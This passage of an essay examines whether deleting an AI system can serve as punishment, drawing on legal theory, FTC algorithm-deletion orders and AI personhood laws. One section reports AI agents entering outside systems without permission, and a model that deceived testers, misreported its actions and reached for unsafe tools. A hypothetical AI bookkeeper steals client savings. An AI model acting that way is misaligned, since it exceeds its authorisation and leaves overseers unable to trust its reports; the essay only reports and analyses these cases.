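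In *Revenge against Robots*, Mulligan (2018) suggests erasing some or all of a robot's memory and making it relearn how to behave, at least when the robot is unique, hard to replace, or worth much more than the damage it did. Whether this reforms the robot or replaces it with a better-behaved successor depends on how much of the robot's identity lay in its memory.

Altehenger and Menges expect AI systems to learn from blame more readily than people do. In one of their examples, a human supervisor adjusts a system's priorities after enough complaints. In another, the system adjusts its own priorities after training on many examples of blame. They write that once a system had learned, it wouldn't suffer from weakness of will, and that a well-designed one wouldn't try to shift the blame onto someone else. None of this requires anyone to believe that the process harms the system.

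### Incapacitation

Deletion works best as a punishment when the aim is incapacitation. *Punishing Robots* describes incapacitating an autonomous weapon as merely switching it off or destroying it. This doesn't depend on whether the weapon suffers or whether the public thinks it does.

There is reason to doubt that deleting a dangerous AI is punishment, because we would also delete one that had done nothing wrong. Suppose engineers test a hospital's new AI before it treats anyone and discover that it would have given patients fatal doses. They would delete it to protect patients, which is the same reason a court would have for deleting it after the deaths. If deletion burdens the AI at all, the burden is a side effect of protecting people, whereas punishment is partly meant to impose a burden.

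The law on dangerous dogs is similar. Mulligan compares robots to animals and cites a Californian statute that allows officials to destroy a vicious dog if releasing it would create a significant threat to public health, safety and welfare. The dog has usually bitten someone, but officials have to judge the threat it would pose if released, not what it deserves.

A defender of Hallevy could answer that courts also imprison people partly to protect the public, and everyone still calls it punishment. The law could allow deletion only after a trial and conviction, so that an innocent AI would never be deleted. This would make deletion look more like punishment. But a prisoner bears a burden even if the judge's main aim is public safety. According to the objection, an AI that feels nothing bears no burden, so deleting it would be only a safety measure, even after a trial.

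Deletion may also be more than safety requires. Switching the system off is enough as long as nobody switches it on again. Deletion adds a guarantee against theft, carelessness or a change of mind.

### Expression and the victims

A punishment expresses condemnation only if people understand it that way, so public belief matters more for condemnation than for the other purposes of punishment. If people think deletion is harmless, they may think a court that deletes an AI for killing someone has let it off, much as they would if a court fined a murderer one pound.

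Ying Hu argues in *Robot Criminals* that the law could still censure a robot effectively, but only if the robot can make moral decisions, act on its reasons for them and communicate those reasons. If such a robot falls below society's minimum moral standards, calling it a criminal condemns the wrong and can relieve some of the victims' emotional harm. On this account, the conviction itself condemns the wrong, so it is unclear what deletion would add.

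It is also hard to say which systems meet Hu's condition. Today's chatbots readily give reasons for what they do, but Altehenger and Menges doubt that these systems can explain or justify how they reached their decisions. A robot might give a court a moving account of its motives that had little to do with how it made its decision.

Altehenger and Menges don't think the target of blame needs to understand it. People still condemn American slaveholders and German Nazis who died long ago. This lets them protest, show one another their values, and learn how to act differently. Blaming a self-driving car that endangers pedestrians can serve the same ends even if the car understands nothing. But Altehenger and Menges are defending blame. Their argument makes deletion look unnecessary, because if we can condemn the dead effectively without doing anything to them, we can also condemn a car without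 deleting its software.

Some theorists think that words alone cannot adequately condemn a serious crime, and that only a burden shows that society means it. For them, it matters a great deal whether people see deletion as a burden. But the burden can be very small, since people can accept a nearly harmless sanction as real condemnation. Mulligan mentions the singer Taylor Swift, who won a symbolic dollar in 2017 from a radio presenter who had groped her. Losing a dollar hardly hurt him, but the verdict mattered because a court had publicly found that he did it. The parallel with an AI is loose, because this was a civil case and the man could understand the verdict.

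Deleting software is also routine, so unless a court carried out the sentence with some ceremony, the public could hardly tell it from an ordinary deletion.

Mulligan focuses more on victims than on what society expresses. She distinguishes retribution, which gives a wrongdoer what he deserves, from revenge, which answers a victim's personal desire. She argues that revenge aims at satisfaction, by which she means restoring the standing the victim lost when someone mistreated him. Inflicting harm is only one way to achieve this. Duels, for example, often ended with nobody hurt, and both men could still regard their honour as restored.

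Mulligan argues that victims of a learning robot may have nobody else to take revenge on. If one gardening robot out of thousands starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes, and not even its programmers can explain why, the robot is the most natural answer to what caused the damage. She says being angry with it is then as reasonable as being angry with a dog for biting the postman. She also argues that the robot is either as blameworthy as a human or like a rock, which deserves neither good treatment nor bad. Either way, we have no moral reason to spare it. This is a good argument that revenge wouldn't wrong the robot. But if the robot is like a rock, revenge on it isn't punishment, and Mulligan admits that "revenge" is the more precise word.

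Deletion may not satisfy anyone, however. Mulligan cites a study in which revenge was satisfying when the wrongdoer suffered and recognised that he was suffering because of what he had done. A robot may not be able to show this recognition in a way that people appreciate, so she wants an official body or the public to supply it. She also accepts that people who firmly believe robots aren't real in this sense might feel little or nothing. Deletion would seem harmless to these same people. Eng and Yam's finding that punishing a machine feels less like justice than punishing a human also weakens her proposal somewhat.

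Handing a robot over to its victim may be better revenge than deleting it. Mulligan thinks a victim might be most satisfied by "noxal surrender", an early medieval practice in which the authorities gave an animal or object that had killed or badly hurt someone to the victim or his family, who could keep it or destroy it. A family that smashes a robot with a baseball bat can see the damage, but they would have to take an engineer's word that he had deleted a file.

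Both forms of revenge take the robot from its owner, who may have done nothing wrong. People make the same complaint about civil forfeiture, in which American police seize property connected with a crime, even if its owner is innocent. Mulligan answers that a car is only a tool of the person who drives it, while an autonomous robot acts for itself. That explains why someone might target the robot, but the owner loses just as much. She suggests letting owners insure against the loss or keep the robot by paying its value.

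### What it would cost to put an AI in the dock

Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, calls Hallevy, Hu and Mulligan "expansionists" and places Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch among the "moderates". In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch consider cases in which an AI does something that would be a crime if a person had done it, and no guilty human can be identified. They think there is a coherent case for punishing the AI. They argue that companies already face criminal liability without having minds of their own, that punishing AI could deter and condemn, and that it needn't punish anyone beyond their culpability.

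Abbott and Sarch think that an AI could in theory be punished, but they conclude that punishing AI isn't justified because it could be costly and would require radical changes to the law. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and perhaps wider civil liability. A supporter of punishment might reply that victims want a response to the machine itself, which a damages award doesn't give them, but there is little evidence that victims want this.

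In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant object to an earlier step, giving AI systems legal personhood at all. If an AI can be a defendant, the people behind it may shield themselves by blaming it when something goes wrong, and courts would have no effective way to hold the AI to account. An AI company might see deleting one old model as a small loss if that settled a case.

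Hu replies that convicting a robot doesn't absolve its manufacturer, trainer or owner, who remain liable for their own crimes. She adds that the process might even help to identify them. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice prosecutors would need the time and money to pursue the humans as well, when the public already has a culprit in the robot.

Making AIs liable to punishment could also give them rights. The *Hot Air* article reports Hallevy as saying that companies can sue people, other companies and even their own shareholders as part of the "deal" that makes them criminally liable, and that he sees no significant difference for AI. An AI sentenced to deletion might then be entitled to appeal.

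### One offence, a thousand instances

Punishing an AI by deleting it assumes that a court can tell which AI to delete. An essay from the Future of Life Institute raises the idea of a digital death penalty for AI systems that break the law, but says it would be hard to impose on a system that runs in the cloud or across several jurisdictions.

Suppose a company runs one model as a thousand bookkeepers. All the instances use the same weights, but each has its own clients and sees only their accounts. One of them quietly moves a client's savings into a false account. The company has several options:

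| Act | What ends | What remains | Could it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the guilty instance | One running copy and its working memory | 999 instances and all the weights | Yes |
| Erasing one copy of the weights | One set of files | The other copies, and perhaps the guilty instance | Yes |
| Erasing all the weights and stopping every instance | The model | The training data and methods | Not with this model |
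| Erasing everything, then retraining from the same data | The old model | A new model much like it | Quite possibly |

Stopping the guilty instance is the most precise sentence, because it affects only the bookkeeper that took the money. But if that instance was due to finish its work at five o'clock, it loses only an afternoon, so even on the deprivation account the harm is tiny. Stopping it doesn't make the public much safer either, because the other instances have the same weights. If each job carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of theft, and the 999 remaining bookkeepers each do one more job, the chance that at least one of them steals is about 63 per cent.

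Erasing one copy of the weights achieves even less. A running instance has loaded the weights into its computer's memory, so it may not stop when somebody deletes the original file. The company can also restore the file from another copy within minutes. A court that ordered only this could announce that it had deleted the AI while the company could still run it.

Only erasing every copy and stopping every instance reliably prevents the model from stealing again, but this also ends 999 bookkeepers that stole nothing. Whether that is unjust depends on whether the offender is one instance or the whole model. If each instance is a separate being, the court has executed 999 innocents along with the thief. If the model is a single being that acts in a thousand places, the court has punished only the offender, and it is no defence that the other instances stole nothing. Someone who thinks none of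 them can be harmed will object only to the cost.

This creates a dilemma for retribution, because deleting only the guilty instance takes almost nothing from it, while a deletion broad enough to resemble the death penalty may mostly affect others.

Retraining creates a further problem for deletion as a punishment. Training normally starts from random numbers and takes the data in a random order, so the same data produces different weights but similar behaviour. The new bookkeeper did not steal the client's savings, and punishing it for the theft would be like jailing a man for what his twin did. But it may well have the same tendency to steal, in which case the deletion has done little to prevent another theft. To the client, it looks like the same bookkeeper. A user who believes that a companion's character can move from one model to another would say that it is the same one, and that it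 was only gone until the retraining finished.

To protect the next client, the company would have to do more than erase the old model's weights. It could remove examples of fraud from the training data, or train the new model specifically not to steal. It could have tried the same training on the old model without deleting it. A court that wants to make sure the company does any of this, or doesn't bring the old model back, has to direct its order at the company.

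## What happens now when an AI system that caused harm is withdrawn or deleted?

Since 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete AI models, mostly because the companies built them with data they had no right to use. Lawyers call this remedy "algorithmic disgorgement". To disgorge is to give up what one gained by doing wrong, which in these cases is the model.

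The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the use of algorithm deletion as a legal remedy to the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected data from Facebook users. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to delete any algorithms that came even partly from that data.

### Destroying a model because of its data

Everalbum, a Californian company, ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company said it wouldn't apply facial recognition to users' photos unless they turned the feature on. For most users it was already on, and until April 2019 they couldn't turn it off. Everalbum also extracted millions of faces from the photos, combined them with faces from public datasets, and used them to develop facial recognition technology, some of which it sold to other businesses. When people closed their accounts, it kept the photos it had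 promised to delete.

In 2021 Everalbum agreed to delete those photos, along with the "face embeddings" (numbers that describe a face) of users who hadn't consented to them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* also required the company to destroy any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. Everalbum had 90 days to do this and then had to confirm in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had.

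The sworn statement is a practical way to deal with software being easy to copy. The FTC didn't have to identify every file, because someone at the company would commit a crime by lying about whether any were left. The order also binds any company that takes over the business.

Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains why deleting the photos alone wasn't enough. A model is a product of its training data, so a company that deleted the data but kept the model would still have much of what it took. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2021) wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He called this a change of course because the FTC had earlier let Google and Facebook keep technology improved with wrongly obtained data.

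The FTC has since used the remedy against larger companies:

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Models to destroy | Other sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about facial recognition | Any built even partly with their photos | No fine |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data without parental permission | Any derived from that data | $1.5 million |
| Amazon's Ring, 2023 | Gave employees nearly unlimited access to customers' videos | Any derived from videos it unlawfully reviewed | $5.8 million |
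| Rite Aid, 2023 | Wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Any developed with images from its surveillance | Five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance |

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that hundreds of users signed up as over 13, later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, and could still use the app. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that nobody had alleged that Kurbo trained any algorithm on the children's data, so the companies may have had no model to destroy.

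In the first three cases, the model's behaviour played little or no part in the decision to delete it. Everalbum would have had to destroy its models even if they had recognised every face correctly and never hurt anyone. This reasoning would not apply to a model that killed a patient if its developer had obtained all the training data lawfully.

The closest case to deleting an AI after it caused harm involves Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, it used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, sometimes matching customers to people suspected of offences thousands of miles away. Employees followed innocent customers, searched them, or accused them of theft in front of their families. False matches were more likely at shops in mostly Black and Asian areas.

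Even so, the FTC ordered Rite Aid to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms developed with them, whether or not those algorithms had made mistakes. Rite Aid also had to direct third parties to do the same. Outside vendors had supplied the technology, and if a vendor had built its system entirely from other pictures, the system that wrongly identified the customers apparently didn't have to be deleted. Shoppers' protection came from the five-year ban, which Rite Aid could have complied with by switching the system off.

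### Who loses when a model goes?

In each case the company bore the loss, but FTC officials didn't necessarily see the deletion as punishing the company. Chopra regretted that Everalbum didn't have to pay a penalty, so he evidently didn't count the loss of its models as one. He explained that the FTC had no power to fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it acted against WW, also listed the penalty separately from the deletion of data and destruction of algorithms.

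Some observers outside the FTC called the deletion a penalty. Davis Wright Tremaine expected it might become a standard penalty. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* describes it as stricter than other remedies for breaches of children's privacy, because the company can't profit from the data later.

On this view, disgorgement isn't a punishment, just as a thief who has to return a bicycle is no worse off than if he had never stolen it. But Everalbum had to destroy any model built even in small part with users' photos, including what came from public datasets and its engineers' work. Losing more than it took looks more like hard treatment for wrongdoing. However, Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so the order did not establish that it had done anything wrong.

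The size of the loss is also hard to judge from outside. JD Supra's *FTC Settles with Everalbum Over Misuse of Facial Recognition Technology* notes that Everalbum shut down the Ever app in August 2020, several months before the settlement. Its facial recognition business continued under the name Paravision.

A 2026 case separates deletion from blame more clearly. The dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, in 2014. In March 2026 the FTC settled with OkCupid without requiring any deletion. Reuters reports in *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) that Clarifai then said it had deleted three million photos and the facial recognition models trained on them. Nobody had accused Clarifai or its models of breaking the law. Representative Lori Trahan welcomed the news and added that misconduct by AI companies should never go unanswered.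 She wanted a response to what the companies had done, and the models were only the means.

The FTC may now be giving up deletion as a remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although all options remained open. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy didn't require any deletion. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC also set aside an order in December 2025 that had banned the company Rytr from offering an AI tool for writing reviews. The order was a ban rather than a deletion, but its reversal fits the same trend. Meador was discussing remedies for companies' privacy practices, not whether a model might mind being deleted.

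### What OpenAI did with its models in 2026

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI entered outside systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A person who did the same might go to prison, but OpenAI responded by changing how it trained and tested its models.

On 25 September the company announced that it had paused training its most capable models. It would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, its director of strategic communication said in a statement quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). A pause of this kind leaves a model's weights as they were on the last day of training, and engineers can continue from there.

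OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out long tasks without human help, and cancelled its planned October release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model gave up less readily on hard tasks than before, but in internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tried to use external tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model didn't meet the company's standard for staying within its authorisation or for telling users clearly what it had done.

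OpenAI cancelled the release but reportedly kept the base model for further training. A base model is the version before developers train it to behave in a particular way, for example as an assistant. OpenAI could then try to produce a better-behaved model without starting again. Users of companion chatbots would probably disagree about whether the result was still the same model.

The cancellation is easier to understand as a safety decision than as a punishment. Jain's reasons concerned how the model would behave if people used it, and they would have applied even if no agent had ever broken into anything. The model had not been released to the public, so it lost little that it already had. On the deprivation account, it lost at most the future it would have had in ChatGPT.

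Neither OpenAI's statements nor the news reports describe any of this as punishment. Journalists described the model's conduct in moral terms but what happened to it in commercial terms. A typical headline is *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). But we wouldn't expect companies or reporters to want revenge, and the best-known victim, Hugging Face, was itself an AI company. Pollsters don't seem to have asked the public whether the models deserved anything worse, so the absence of talk about punishment is weak evidence that people didn't want it.

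The one official who responded angrily, Florida attorney general James Uthmeier, directed his anger at OpenAI. He had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Prosecutors had earlier reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. In September, Uthmeier asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and from misrepresenting the chatbot as having human attributes. WLRN's list of his requests doesn't include deleting ChatGPT.

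Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes OpenAI's earlier reply that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime" and is a general-purpose tool. OpenAI and the attorney general disagree about whether the company is to blame, but neither proposes to put ChatGPT on trial.

### Can an AI be an offender in law?

Uthmeier has also called for criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots "engage in criminal activity", in WLRN's words. That wording, which may be loose, describes the chatbot as committing the crime, though the corporation would be punished for it. The chatbot itself can't be tried, because criminal courts try persons, and the law counts a corporation as a person but not a chatbot.

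Some American states have explicitly ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that forbids granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies, including courts, to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and that also covers bodies of water, land, plants and weather. The lawmakers were probably thinking mainly of rights, since campaigners elsewhere have won legal rights for rivers. But something that can't be a legal person can't be a defendant either, so these laws are also an obstacle to Hallevy's proposal to convict an AI.

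Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is more detailed. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company, and make an AI's owner or user responsible for harm the AI causes. Declaring a machine nonsentient can't make it so, but in practice the clause would spare courts from having to hear evidence on the question.

None of these measures would prevent a court from ordering an AI's deletion. A dangerous dog isn't a legal person, but officials can still have it destroyed. A court could deal with an AI that isn't a legal person as property or as a hazard, but could not convict the AI before ordering its deletion.

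In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The proposal concerned compensation, perhaps from an insurance fund, and had little to do with punishment. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against it in 2018, partly because they thought it would let manufacturers escape responsibility. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its duties on the companies and people who develop, sell and use AI.

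### What investigators lose when someone deletes a model

Deleting an AI soon after it causes harm can destroy the evidence of why it did so. Air crash investigators collect the wreckage, and the equivalent for an AI includes its weights, its memory, and the records of what it read and did.

The records alone may not be enough. In the Florida case, prosecutors can read what ChatGPT wrote to the accused man. But to find out whether it would have answered other people the same way, or whether a small change to its instructions would have made it refuse, they would have to run the same version many times, because a chatbot's answers vary. If OpenAI had erased that version, neither prosecutors nor OpenAI could run this test, even though the results might support the company's defence.

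Retraining can have the same effect because it changes the model's weights. Unless engineers saved a copy first, the model that caused the harm no longer exists. A developer who quickly fixes a fault in good faith may prevent anyone from finding out what it was, and investigators could then have trouble telling whether other models have it too.

Keeping the weights doesn't guarantee that investigators can explain the harm. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the tools it could use and the other systems it was interacting with, and they may be unable to recreate all of these. If the harm arose in a single instance, its working memory may have disappeared when the task ended, long before anyone considered deleting the system.

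The FTC's Everalbum order let the company keep material it would otherwise have had to destroy if the law required it to be preserved, for example as evidence in pending litigation. The company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. Within 30 days of the legal duty ending, it had to confirm under oath that it had destroyed the material.

A court could handle a dangerous model the same way, by having the company stop every instance and give investigators a sealed copy. This would protect the public almost as well as deletion, as long as the copy stays sealed. Victims who want the AI deleted would have to wait, perhaps for years if there are appeals.

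A home robot may hold the only copy of the evidence. If the owner of the robot that hit the girl in China wiped it to make amends, he might erase the only proof that the fault lay in its program rather than in how he had used it.
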